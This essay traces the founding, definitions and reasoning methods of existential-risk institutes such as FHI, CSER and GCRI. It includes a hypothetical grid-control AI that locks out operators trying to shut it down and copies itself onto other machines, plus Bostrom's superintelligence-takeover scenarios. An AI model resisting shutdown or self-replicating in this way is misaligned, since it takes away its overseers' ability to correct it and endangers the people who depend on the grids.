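# How Existential Risk Institutes Differed in Method, Framing and Research Agenda

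## Which institutes studied existential risk, and what did they have in common?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. From 2005, a few institutes, most of them at British and American universities, specialized in these risks. The best known were the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. Their researchers worked on pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and, increasingly, artificial intelligence. Many of them knew one another and depended on the same donors. They agreed that universities had neglected existential risk, but disagreed about how to define it, how to reason about it and what to do first.

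### The main terms

People worried about human extinction before the institutes existed. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other prominent scientists warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might put an end to the human race. In the 1980s the astronomer Carl Sagan publicised the idea of nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and harvests fail. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), a history of the field, dates its beginning as a unified subject to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Earlier writers had mostly studied one danger at a time, but Bostrom treated the dangers as a class and included outcomes that some people would survive, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Later researchers disputed his exact definition.

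Global catastrophic risk is the wider term, covering serious harm on a world scale whether or not humanity could recover. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's population would be a global catastrophe, but it would be existential only if it permanently destroyed humanity's prospects.

Much of the field's growth came from effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to find where effort and money do the most good. Many of them adopted longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a leading moral priority. According to Beard and Torres, the reasoning is that most people who will ever exist will live in the future, so anyone who wants to help as many people as possible should consider the future, and the most obvious way to help is to make extinction less likely. In a history that runs to 2020, they judged that a large portion of the field's scholars,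 maybe a significant majority, were longtermist effective altruists.

Not everyone came to the field that way. The cosmologist Martin Rees, a founder of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), had been active in the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament as a student and, in the 1980s, in the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists discuss arms control, according to the centre's *CSER's 10 Year Anniversary* (2021).

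Work on artificial intelligence divides into technical AI safety, research on how to build AI systems that do what people intend, and AI governance, research on the laws, norms, institutions and incentives that shape how people build and use AI. A technical researcher might study how a machine could infer a person's aims from her behaviour, while a governance researcher might ask what would stop companies in a race from releasing unsafe systems. FHI took up technical safety first. According to Anders Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), its members added governance because they came to think that even a full technical solution might not be enough, since putting it into practice was a separate set of problems.

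### The institutes and their origins

Bostrom founded FHI in 2005, initially for three years. He brought together philosophers, mathematicians, computer scientists and economists, and tried to shield them from ordinary academic pressures. In the early years, much of the work concerned the ethics of human enhancement, such as improving people's cognitive abilities. Sandberg, who worked there, dates the turn towards AI to a conference in January 2011. By then Bostrom was writing a book on existential risk, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014), about AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field.

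The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) came out of a different profession, risk analysis. Seth Baum and Tony Barrett met at a conference of the Society for Risk Analysis, the leading society for people who study risk of any kind, and in 2011 they set up GCRI as a nonprofit think tank outside any university.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) grew out of a conversation in a Copenhagen taxi in 2011, when the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, discussed how little research there was on global catastrophes. They launched the centre at Cambridge with Rees the following year. Tallinn later recalled that the three founders each had a different centre in mind: one with strong links to the British government, one that would raise the impact of the topic in the world, and one that would do deep academic research. The first postdoctoral researchers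 did not start until September 2015, according to CSER's *About us* page.

The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, has done more organising of meetings, funding and campaigning than research. In January 2015, CSER helped it organise a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. Its first round of grants that year supported researchers at several of the other institutes.

Two centres devoted wholly to AI followed in 2016. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center*, announced the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which he and colleagues had planned at CSER. Its remit extended beyond CSER's concern with catastrophic AI risk and superintelligence to nearer problems such as autonomous weapons. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), at Berkeley, had a narrower focus and was led by Stuart Russell, co-author of one of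 the most widely used AI textbooks. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* lists seven collaborators beside him, six computer scientists and a psychologist. The center's *CHAI 2022 Progress Report* (2022) gives its aim as "provably beneficial" AI, meaning systems that people can still control even as those systems approach or exceed human decision-making ability.

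Unlike the other institutes, the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) studied existential risk as only one of its topics. The philosopher Hilary Greaves established it at Oxford in 2018. The institute's *History of GPI* describes its mission as work on unresolved questions that matter to people who want to do the most good, counting everyone impartially. Its staff wrote about longtermism and AI, but also about animal welfare, charitable giving and the ethics of population size.

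| Institute | Host | Founders | Main disciplines | Stated purpose | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute (2005) | University of Oxford | Nick Bostrom | Philosophy, computer science, mathematics, economics | Study big-picture questions for human civilisation | Closed April 2024 |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (2011) | None (US think tank) | Seth Baum, Tony Barrett | Risk analysis, social science, policy | Find the best ways to confront the gravest threats to humanity | Active |
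| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (2012) | University of Cambridge | Huw Price, Martin Rees, Jaan Tallinn | Philosophy, natural sciences, law, policy | Reduce the risk of human extinction or civilisational collapse | Active |
| Future of Life Institute (2014) | None (nonprofit) | Max Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn and others | Policy, communications and grant-making more than any one discipline | Steer powerful technologies towards benefiting life and away from extreme risks | Active |
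| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (2016) | University of Cambridge, with partner universities | Huw Price (first director), with Zoubin Ghahramani and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Philosophy, machine learning, history, literary studies, design | Explore the nature, ethics and impact of AI | Active |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016) | University of California, Berkeley, with branches at Cornell and Michigan | Stuart Russell | Computer science, some cognitive science | Turn AI research towards provably beneficial systems | Active |
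| Global Priorities Institute (2018) | University of Oxford | Hilary Greaves | Philosophy, economics, psychology | Answer open questions about how to do the most good | Closed July 2025 |

Both of the closed institutes were at Oxford. At Cambridge, CSER and the Leverhulme Centre are now both part of the Institute for Technology and Humanity, and CSER's new director, S.M. Amadae, has launched an open textbook and course on nuclear weapons, as the University of Cambridge's *Nuclear weapons are back in the headlines* reports. The Leverhulme Centre once had a partner group at Oxford under Bostrom, but the University of Cambridge's *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* now lists partners only at Imperial College London and Berkeley. In the United States, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (2026) invited about 250 people to its tenth annual workshop, and the Future of Life Institute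 issued a summer 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index. GCRI's focus has shifted somewhat since it began. Baum (2026), in *Greetings*, describes a new series of studies on the decline of American democracy and its bearing on catastrophic risk, alongside continuing work on AI and war.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) also studied existential risk but never had a university host. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded it as the Singularity Institute, and its researchers concentrated on the technical problem of making a superintelligent machine safe. GCRI and the Future of Life Institute were independent too, but MIRI contrasts more sharply with FHI because the two shared a central worry. In FHI's early years, Sandberg recalls, staff felt strong pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise as academic work, and professors from outside the institute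 sat on its appointment panels. MIRI's staff didn't have to satisfy a faculty, but they also lacked the standing of a university affiliation.

### What they shared

All of them were trying to win respect for a subject that many academics thought eccentric. Bostrom liked to point out that scholars had published far more papers on dung beetles than on human extinction. Tallinn later recalled that in 2011 the field was short of money, talented researchers and reputation. He thought academics needed all three before they would risk their careers on such topics. The early institutes were also small. Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, included FHI, CSER, GCRI and MIRI in a short list of organisations that worked on global catastrophic risks broadly, and described the listed groups as quite small in staff and budget.

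The institutes also believed that studying existential risk required more than one discipline, though they acted on this to different degrees. At CSER, a philosopher of science, an ecologist, a disaster lawyer, a computational geneticist, a conservation biologist and a cosmologist published a joint paper in 2018 on how to classify catastrophes. At CHAI, nearly all the senior people came from computer science.

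### Siblings and rivals

Sandberg calls FHI and CSER "sibling institutes", and they were connected mainly through Ó hÉigeartaigh, the computational geneticist in that group of six. He was FHI's administrator when Price, Rees and Tallinn announced CSER in November 2012, before it had premises or long-term funding. A donation from Tallinn then bought part of Ó hÉigeartaigh's time from FHI so that he could get the Cambridge centre running, and he became its founding executive director.

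In January 2013 the two institutes applied together to the European Research Council for a project called "A New Science of Existential Risk". Bostrom, Price, Rees and the Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta were to lead it, and the money would have paid for CSER's first five-year research programme. FHI's staff were helping to raise funds for what could have become their main competitor, and they regarded its establishment as a high priority in its own right.

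The institutes formed more ties as the field grew. Bostrom and Russell each led a partner group of the Leverhulme Centre, and Oxford and Cambridge researchers ran a joint centre on AI strategy with a grant from the Future of Life Institute. Baum writes in *Bio* that he sits on CSER's advisory board.

The institutes did compete for staff, if only because there were so few suitable people. When Ó hÉigeartaigh announced the Leverhulme Centre in December 2015, he promised about ten new postdoctoral posts. FHI and MIRI were already hiring, and CSER was about to. Sandberg remembers that FHI's vacancies drew plenty of applicants but that many were too narrow in their interests, so a good generalist who went to Cambridge was a loss to Oxford. Yet Ó hÉigeartaigh listed the other institutes' vacancies in the same announcement, which suggests that he cared more about people entering the field than about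 which institute they joined.

The institutes also sought money from the same few donors. The Future of Life Institute, for example, gave grants to researchers at FHI and to Russell, and its *University of Cambridge* grant page shows that it later helped to pay for CSER's director. When Open Philanthropy agreed to support CHAI's launch, its staff knew of no other funder likely to provide substantial money soon. With so few donors, a grant to one institute could easily mean that another missed out. Joint applications eased this competition, as did the hope that each new centre would make it easier for everyone to raise money for the subject.

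The institutes' lasting rivalry was over how to define their subject. Baum (2015) told effective altruists on an online forum that they were often confused about what GCRI meant by "global catastrophic risk". He meant catastrophes that could cause major permanent harm, which is close to what some others meant by "existential risk". The choice of words mattered because donors and recruits learned from it which dangers counted. An institute that judged every danger by the loss of a vast future would rank dangers differently from one that also gave weight to disasters humanity would survive.

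### Who wrote the histories

Participants wrote the main accounts of these events. Sandberg warns at the start of his report on FHI that it will be neither unbiased nor complete. The report is franker than most institutional histories. He includes a section on FHI's failures and acknowledges that on many topics outside associates did most of the work of building the field. He also credits FHI with pioneering the systematic study of existential risk, and he gives only one side of its quarrels with the Oxford philosophy faculty.

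Beard and Torres describe themselves as researchers in the field, and Beard worked at CSER. They sort its history into three "waves", which they say did not replace one another. The first grew around Bostrom and transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. The second grew around effective altruism. Researchers in the third study whole global systems and admit a wider range of ethical views, and CSER's 2018 paper is one of its leading examples. Beard and Torres also name Torres as the first scholar to propose one of the third wave's concepts, "agential risk", the danger from people who might use a powerful technology to destroy the world. Someone who had spent those years at FHI might have divided the history differently.

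Open Philanthropy was separate from the institutes, but it funded some of them, and Berkeley staff reviewed its page on CHAI before publication. Accounts like these are good evidence for dates, appointments and the founders' aims, most of which other records can confirm. They are much weaker evidence that an institute changed anyone's mind, because the writers had a stake in whether it did.

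## How did each institute define the danger and explain its causes?

The institutes' disagreement over definitions goes back to a paper that Bostrom published three years before he founded FHI. Most later researchers either adopted his definition or argued with it. FHI's staff refined it, while researchers at CSER and GCRI shifted attention from the value of the future to how societies break down.

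### Bostrom's definition and his four classes

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they threaten and how badly. He called a risk "endurable" if those affected could recover and "terminal" if they couldn't. Car theft is an endurable risk to one person and a recession is an endurable risk to a country, whereas a fatal car crash and genocide are terminal. A world war with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, would be a horrible global disaster but an endurable one, because humanity could eventually recover. An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning that its outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

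By potential, Bostrom meant above all the chance to become "posthuman", with abilities far beyond those of people today. He divided existential disasters into four classes according to what becomes of that chance:

- A bang is sudden extinction, by accident or on purpose.
- In a crunch, people survive but never reach posthumanity, perhaps because civilisation collapses and they have already used up the easily mined coal and oil they would need to rebuild it.
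- A shriek is a posthuman world that realises only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable.
- In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation gradually loses the things we value, for example because competition eliminates anyone who spends resources on play or art.

Bostrom put AI in more than one class of risk. He listed eleven kinds of bang in rough order of probability and ranked "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth, behind the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in. In his example, someone asks a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a calculator, killing the person who asked. Under shrieks he listed a flawed superintelligence that takes over and carries out its faulty goals, and a small group that controls the first superintelligence and chooses its goals. He left supervolcanoes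 and the loss of biodiversity off the list of bangs because he thought them too unlikely to cause a terminal disaster.

Bostrom included "technological arrest" among the crunches, so on this scheme even a peaceful world that stopped inventing things would be an existential disaster. He accepted that humanity would therefore have no chance of avoiding such a disaster without technology, and he didn't recommend a general halt. He wanted governments and researchers to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, and he thought superintelligence was worth having early because it could help with the other dangers.

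His rule for action, "Maxipok", was to maximise the probability of an okay outcome, meaning one that avoids existential disaster. He contrasted it with the rule of choosing the act with the best worst case. Some risk of extinction remains whatever we do, so he argued that a person following that second rule would assume the end was coming and just enjoy the time left. Maxipok doesn't rank existential disasters against each other, so it treats both extinction and permanent stagnation as failures.

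### How many lives are at stake

In 2013 Bostrom restated the case in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* and added numbers. He used expected value, which multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results. He cautiously estimated that an existential catastrophe would mean the loss of more than 10¹⁶ lives, leaving out space settlement and minds run on computers. A billion people at a time, each living for a century, would reach that total in a billion years.

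If a policy cuts the risk by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁸, the expected gain is 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸, or a hundred million lives. This matches Bostrom's conclusion, quoted in Thorstad's *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, that the cut is worth at least "a hundred times the value of a million human lives".

The printed result of Bostrom's second calculation doesn't follow from his premises. He took 10⁵² lives as a lower bound for what a technologically mature civilisation could support, and gave that estimate only a 1 per cent chance of being correct, which leaves 10⁵⁰ expected lives. Cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻² = 10⁻²⁰) would therefore be worth 10³⁰ lives. Bostrom wrote that the cut would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, which is 10¹¹ × 10⁹ = 10²⁰. Contributors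 to an online discussion, *help me understand this expected value calculation*, noticed that his figure is too small by a factor of ten billion. From his premises, the cut should be worth 10²¹ times as much as a billion lives.

Correcting the mistake strengthens Bostrom's argument. But the exact numbers matter little to it, since anyone who accepts the premises would choose the same priorities with either figure.

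The premises are harder to defend than the arithmetic. Thorstad argues that writers have inflated estimates like these, and one way to do so is by overlooking later dangers. Preventing extinction this century secures 10¹⁶ lives only if the following centuries are safe too. If every century carried a 1 per cent chance of extinction, humanity could expect to last roughly another hundred centuries. With a billion people in each, that makes 10¹¹ lives. The same tiny cut in this century's risk would then be worth about a thousand lives instead of a hundred million.

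Some philosophers also deny that people who never exist have lost anything. Jan Narveson, whom Beard and Torres quote, held that utilitarians favour making people happy but are "neutral about making happy people". If he was right, extinction would be terrible for the people it killed, but the absence of future generations would not make it worse.

Expected value reasoning can give strange results when probabilities are very small. In the thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger promises you immense happiness in return for your wallet. You are almost certain he is lying, but if he promises enough, strictly maximizing expected value requires you to hand it over. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves, at GPI, was more careful than Bostrom had been, concluding that even a tiny reduction in risk "could plausibly" score very highly, so existential risks should plausibly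 be among our top priorities.

### Existential risk as lost expected value

Two FHI researchers were dissatisfied with Bostrom's definition. In his 2013 version, an existential risk threatens extinction or the "permanent and drastic destruction" of humanity's potential for desirable development. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) applied this definition to a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and rules for thousands of years, until a supervolcano kills everyone. If nobody can ever escape the regime, the catastrophe happens when it takes power. Bostrom's definition supports that conclusion, whereas a definition limited to extinction would place the catastrophe at the eruption.

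Even if people have a slight chance of escape, the takeover still seems to be an existential catastrophe. Yet if they do later get free, the loss wasn't permanent and Bostrom's definition no longer fits. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore proposed a test based on expected value, under which an event counts as an existential catastrophe if it wipes out most of the value the future could be expected to hold.

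Suppose a free future is worth 100 units, life under the regime is worth nothing, and the chance of escape is 2 per cent. The takeover reduces expected value from 100 to 2. If the last hope of escape disappears, expected value falls from 2 to 0, which is a second existential catastrophe. If people escape, it returns to 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord called a large gain of this kind an "existential eucatastrophe", after Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale, and called the chance of one "existential hope".

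Cotton-Barratt and Ord used "value" to mean whatever we care about, so someone can use their definition without sharing Bostrom's enthusiasm for posthumanity. Using it still requires a view about which futures are good and how probable each one is. Bostrom had relied in 2002 on the best available subjective estimate of probability. Cotton-Barratt and Ord meant objective probabilities, but didn't explain how anyone could find them for a world dictatorship. They expected all the definitions to agree in most cases and recommended the plainer term "extinction risk" wherever it was adequate.

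One writer suggested in an online post about the paper, also called *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, that MIRI was trying to reduce existential risk and CSER to increase existential hope. In the paper, increasing existential hope means preparing the world for whatever obstacles come, and much of CSER's research fits that description.

### Collapse, resilience and critical systems

CSER's stated purpose covers civilisational collapse as well as extinction. Under Bostrom's scheme, a collapse is existential only if the survivors never rebuild, which is very hard to know in advance. CSER's researchers could study collapse without settling whether the survivors would rebuild. Adrian Currie, a philosopher who worked there, defined existential risk more loosely still, as "a threat to some thing's existence", in a passage that Beard and Torres quote. The thing might be the human species or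 crucial aspects of a civilisation. Other researchers preferred the term "global catastrophic risk" and set a threshold for it, such as the death of about a tenth of the world's population.

GCRI had already published a framework for understanding how such disasters happen. In 2014 Baum and Itsuki Handoh, who models the earth system, combined existential risk with the idea of planetary boundaries, which are proposed limits on how far people can safely disturb the climate, the water cycle and other natural processes. They added human resilience, the ability of societies to adapt when those processes change. Their "probabilistic threshold" lies between small changes, which societies could almost certainly manage, and very large ones, which would almost certainly be unmanageable. Beyond that threshold, society could shift into a state with far fewer people and less development, or die out.

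On this view, how dangerous environmental damage is depends on more than the amount of damage. A society with food reserves could survive a run of bad harvests that would ruin a society without them. Beard and Torres think the framework is important, but say that it is underdeveloped and that researchers have applied it only informally.

*Classifying global catastrophic risks* (2018), by Avin, Wintle and four other CSER researchers, draws on planetary boundaries and on Baum and Handoh's work. It explains a catastrophe by three things: a critical system that fails, a mechanism that spreads the harm around the world, and a human failure to prevent or limit it. One example is a large asteroid, whose impact throws up dust that spreads through the atmosphere and blocks sunlight for long enough to destroy the global food supply. People fail to prevent this because they don't have the technology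 to deflect the asteroid.

They call a system critical if disturbing it could greatly reduce humanity's ability to "survive in its current form". They arrange these systems in seven levels, from physical conditions such as a tolerable temperature at the bottom to food supply, health care and utilities at the top. Harm can spread naturally through air and water, along human networks such as air routes and the internet, or through things that copy themselves, including viruses, computer worms and ideologies.

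The human failures range from individual biases to a lack of coordination between governments. Avin and colleagues illustrate them with the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, where the nuclear industry's regulators were also supposed to promote it.

Their method reveals similarities that specialists can miss. Asteroids, supervolcanoes and nuclear war belong to different sciences, but all three could darken the sky and cause mass starvation. A researcher who notices this common mechanism may look beyond measures against a single threat, such as deflecting asteroids or reducing arsenals, and also seek ways to produce food without sunlight, which would help in all three cases.

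The classification contains no probabilities or costs, and Avin and colleagues acknowledge that a measure doesn't deserve priority just because it addresses several risks. They charted eight scenarios, including weaponised AI, by the critical system affected and the means of spread. They left out human failures because including them would have split each scenario into too many versions. The omission is serious because human failures are often what a government can do most about.

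The anthology version of *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2024) describes the paper as a framework for much of CSER's research. This is the centre's own judgement, since Beard, who co-edited the anthology, had worked there.

In CSER's paper, Avin and colleagues measured harm against humanity "in its current form", a large departure from Bostrom, who measured it against what humanity might become and thought that staying as we are for ever would be a disaster. They were closer on the conduct of science. Avin and colleagues wanted research on disruptive technologies to "proceed responsibly", so they, like Bostrom, expected most of it to continue.

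Also in 2018, Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Cedervall Lauta and Matthijs Maas, scholars of disaster law and policy at the University of Copenhagen, borrowed three terms from disaster studies. The hazard is the source of harm, the vulnerability is the weakness that lets it do harm, and the exposure is the contact between the two. With a supervolcano, the eruption is the hazard, farming that can fail worldwide is the vulnerability, and the loss of sunlight is the exposure. They took historical studies of collapse to suggest that even a small shock can bring down a fragile society, so an existential catastrophe could begin with a hazard that nobody would call existential. They warned that preventing a pandemic or a nuclear war would achieve little if social strife or ecological collapse wiped out humanity a few decades later.

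FHI's researchers took up some of these ideas. Bostrom later wrote about "civilizational vulnerabilities", such as small groups being able to cause mass destruction easily. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg sorted defences into preventing a disaster, responding before it becomes global, and being resilient enough to survive it. Beard and Torres still find Bostrom too focused on hazards, because he named each vulnerability after an imagined technology.

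### One AI scenario under both schemes

A hypothetical case, which neither Bostrom nor Avin and colleagues discuss, illustrates the practical difference. A company sells an AI system that runs electricity grids in forty countries. The system's designers have set it to keep power flowing at the lowest cost. When operators try to switch it off for repairs, it locks them out and copies itself onto other machines. Engineers then cut it off by force, and grids on several continents go down for months.

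A researcher using Bostrom's scheme starts with the outcome. The event is a bang if copies of the system survive and later kill everyone, a crunch if people live on but never rebuild an industrial society, and a shriek if the system takes over and shapes a posthuman world around cheap electricity. If people restore the power and recover within a generation, the event isn't an existential disaster, even if a billion have died.

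She will therefore want to know whether an AI system could become capable enough to prevent recovery, and how suddenly that might happen. She will also ask how designers can give the system a goal that won't lead it to resist being switched off, and whether they can learn how before anyone builds a more powerful system. These are largely questions for computer scientists and philosophers.

Her counterpart using Avin's scheme begins with the grid. When electricity fails, so do hospitals, water and food distribution. The trouble spreads because forty countries bought the same software and because the system can copy itself like a computer worm. The human failures were that operators trusted the system too much and managers ignored the engineers who doubted it. The company earned more from quick sales than from testing, and no international body could order a shutdown.

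This researcher asks which grids can run by hand, how many countries should depend on one supplier, and who should have authority to disconnect a system. Engineers, lawyers and regulators could start working on those questions now, and some of the answers would also help against ordinary cyberattacks.

Both approaches are incomplete. Manual controls are of little use against a machine that can outwit the people operating them, and Avin's classification doesn't help anyone judge whether a machine can do that. Even a complete theory of machine goals wouldn't explain why forty governments installed an unsafe system. A researcher could combine the schemes, using Avin's to trace the causes and Bostrom's to judge the result.

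### The three waves

Beard and Torres sort these frameworks into three waves of research, distinguished by their definitions, values, classifications and methods. They place Bostrom's 2002 paper in the first wave and Cotton-Barratt and Ord's in the second. The third includes Baum and Handoh, Currie, Avin and colleagues, and the Copenhagen group. First-wave researchers typically traced one cause at a time forward to catastrophe, while third-wave researchers begin with the conditions that let dangers develop.

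Beard and Torres caution that the waves aren't cohesive groups or schools, and that many scholars moved between them without feeling that they had changed their minds. Beard and Torres also say they see themselves in the third wave.

The waves overlap. Baum and Handoh's third-wave paper came out a year before Cotton-Barratt and Ord's second-wave one, and Bostrom's work on vulnerabilities appears in the chapter's account of the third wave. Beard and Torres also seem undecided about how deep the divisions go. Early in the chapter they hope to show that the scholars offer complementary perspectives, but at the end they call the two dominant approaches "in many ways incompatible". Their scheme is helpful for understanding the ideas but of little use for telling the institutes apart, because FHI's researchers contributed to all three waves.

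### The dispute over values

In 2021 two researchers at the best-known institutes, Carla Zoe Cremer at FHI and Luke Kemp at CSER, jointly criticised the dominant definition of existential risk. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) called their target the "techno-utopian approach", which combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and a strong form of longtermism. Total utilitarianism holds that we should maximise the total amount of well-being, partly by bringing more happy people into existence. On the strong form of longtermism, effects on the distant future can outweigh the needs of people alive now. They accepted that not every writer in this tradition held all three beliefs.

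Cremer and Kemp argued that defining existential risk as the loss of humanity's potential brings contested values into what looks like a scientific study of risk, because somebody must decide what that potential is. In 2013, Bostrom linked it to "technological maturity", roughly the highest achievable level of economic productivity and control over nature. By that standard, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technical progress would be an existential catastrophe, as would a nuclear war that kills everyone. Cremer and Kemp doubted that many people would regard the two as equivalent. They gave Bostrom credit for stating his values, because readers could then allow for them. Readers could not do this when other writers left "value" or "potential" undefined.

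Cremer and Kemp found a related problem in *The Precipice* (2020), by FHI's Toby Ord. Ord proposed that humanity should first reduce existential risk to a very low level and only then hold a "Long Reflection" on what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp replied that nobody can tell whether humanity's potential is safe before deciding what that potential is.

The definition also influences which remedies look sensible. If permanent stagnation counts as a catastrophe, so does giving up technological progress, and researchers may prefer making a dangerous technology safer to banning it. Cremer and Kemp thought that writers in this tradition dismissed bans too quickly. They cited the 1976 treaty against weather modification as a weapon, which seems to have discouraged further research.

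They also feared that governments would use the threat of extinction to justify repression. Bostrom had discussed worldwide surveillance, in which everyone would wear a device with cameras and microphones, as a defence against technologies that could devastate civilisation. In 2002 he had defended pre-emptive force against a country that insisted on developing extremely dangerous nanotechnology without adequate regulation.

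Cremer and Kemp proposed that scientists study how likely extinction and global catastrophe are, separately from the debate about which futures are worth having. They also proposed that citizens' assemblies help decide which risks to accept.

Cremer and Kemp's evidence is uneven. They counted 1,046 citations of Bostrom's 2002 and 2013 papers by May 2021, against 24 for the Copenhagen paper, to show that his definition was dominant. But the Copenhagen paper was only three years old, and they called the comparison imperfect. They also cited a 2007 survey in which 90 per cent of 760 members of a transhumanist association were men, to show that transhumanism appealed only to a minority. The association's membership is little evidence of what the public wants from the distant future, and Cremer and Kemp themselves asked for more research on public opinion. They also misreport one of Bostrom's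 estimates, giving 10⁵⁴ years of life as 10⁵⁴ people.

Some of the works Cremer and Kemp criticised already contain answers to these objections. Bostrom called Maxipok a rule of thumb and said there are other moral objectives besides preventing disaster, so he didn't claim that preventing it would justify every sacrifice. Cotton-Barratt and Ord let value mean whatever we care about, and on their definition a loss can be large or small. Someone who prizes equality above invention could conclude that a stable, low-technology world loses very little and is not a catastrophe. Ord also argued that people with quite different moral views have reason to prevent extinction.

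Cremer and Kemp agreed with Ord about extinction but did not agree that this supports strong longtermism. They were also unconvinced by definitions that left open what is valuable, because in practice Ord still described humanity's potential in terms of space settlement and technological progress.

CSER's alternative isn't neutral either. Avin and colleagues aimed to protect humanity "in its current form", and someone who thinks that form is unjust could object as reasonably as Cremer and Kemp objected to technological maturity. Cremer and Kemp conceded that any analysis of risk depends partly on values. They suggested that some scholars might avoid disputes over values by studying only extinction, since almost everyone agrees that it would be bad. But this would leave out the permanent dictatorship that Cotton-Barratt and Ord used to show why extinction was too narrow a definition.

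## How did they reason about events that have never happened?

Bostrom's case for preventing existential risk multiplies an enormous loss by a probability, but nobody can estimate that probability from past frequency because humanity has never gone extinct. FHI researchers looked for hidden errors in how people infer risks from history and from scientific reports, and also surveyed AI researchers. CSER staff preferred to question panels of experts in a fixed series of steps. Baum, at GCRI, borrowed diagrams from safety engineering.

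### What survivors can learn from history

Asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions have left a geological record, so researchers can forecast their frequency by dividing the number of past events by the length of the record. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argued that this method underestimates the worst dangers because of an observation selection effect. Only those who exist or survive can observe the evidence, so geologists will never find traces of an eruption that killed all of their ancestors.

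Their simplest model has one possible volcanic eruption in the past. Suppose it had a 50 per cent chance of happening, and our ancestors had a 10 per cent chance of surviving it. Out of 1,000 planets like Earth, 500 have no eruption and everyone lives. The other 500 have an eruption, and people survive on only 50 of them. That leaves 550 planets with anyone to study the rocks. Geologists will find an eruption on just 50 of those, or about 9 per cent, when the true chance was 5.5 times as high.

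In general, if P is the chance of the catastrophe and Q the chance of surviving it, the true chance exceeds the apparent one by a factor of (1 − P + PQ)/Q. As Q approaches zero, this factor grows without limit. Ćirković and his co-authors concluded that we should have no confidence in estimates based on history of how likely an event is if it would certainly kill everyone.

Other evidence can avoid the problem. Astronomers can look for dangerous asteroids directly instead of relying on craters. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark had earlier used the ages of planets. If cosmic disasters often destroyed whole regions of space, most observers would live on planets that formed early in cosmic history. Earth formed rather late, which suggests that such disasters are rare.

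The main objection came from elsewhere in Oxford, in the GPI working paper *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024). Thomas accepts that nobody could observe a fatal eruption in their own past, but denies that this matters. Thomas argues that our beliefs should depend on the evidence we have, which includes the fact that life has survived for a very long time, and that this survival is itself a reason to think the danger is low.

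The planets can illustrate his point. Suppose we don't know whether Earth is a dangerous planet, with a 50 per cent chance of eruption, or a safer one, with a 10 per cent chance. Out of 1,000 dangerous planets, people survive on 550 and find no trace of an eruption on 500 of those. Out of 1,000 safer planets, people survive on 910 and find no trace on 900.

A geologist with a clean record should favour the safer kind of planet by 1.8 to 1 (900 divided by 500), the same answer she would get by taking the record at face value. If she compares only the surviving planets, she will think the record is very weak evidence, since 91 per cent of surviving dangerous planets have a clean record and so do 99 per cent of surviving safer ones. That comparison omits the fact that the safer planets were also 1.65 times as likely to have a geologist at all. Combining the two ratios gives 1.8 to 1. Thomas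 adds that a Martian, whose existence never depended on volcanoes on Earth, should draw the same conclusion from the same rocks.

The dispute is therefore about whether people may count their own existence as evidence. Anyone who takes survival for granted from the start will still see an anthropic shadow. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an online post, comes to agree that the simple method is probably fine, but admits a high chance of having missed something. The argument mainly concerns natural hazards, since AI has left no geological record to correct.

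### The chance that the argument is wrong

Where there is no record, scientists may calculate a risk from theory. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a calculation of this kind gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

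P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. Its argument looks solid, so we give it only a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw. Even if it is flawed, disaster is still unlikely, say one in a thousand. The chance that the argument is sound and disaster happens is then about one in a billion, and the chance that the argument is flawed and disaster happens is one in a million (0.001 × 0.001). The total is about a thousand times the report's estimate, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

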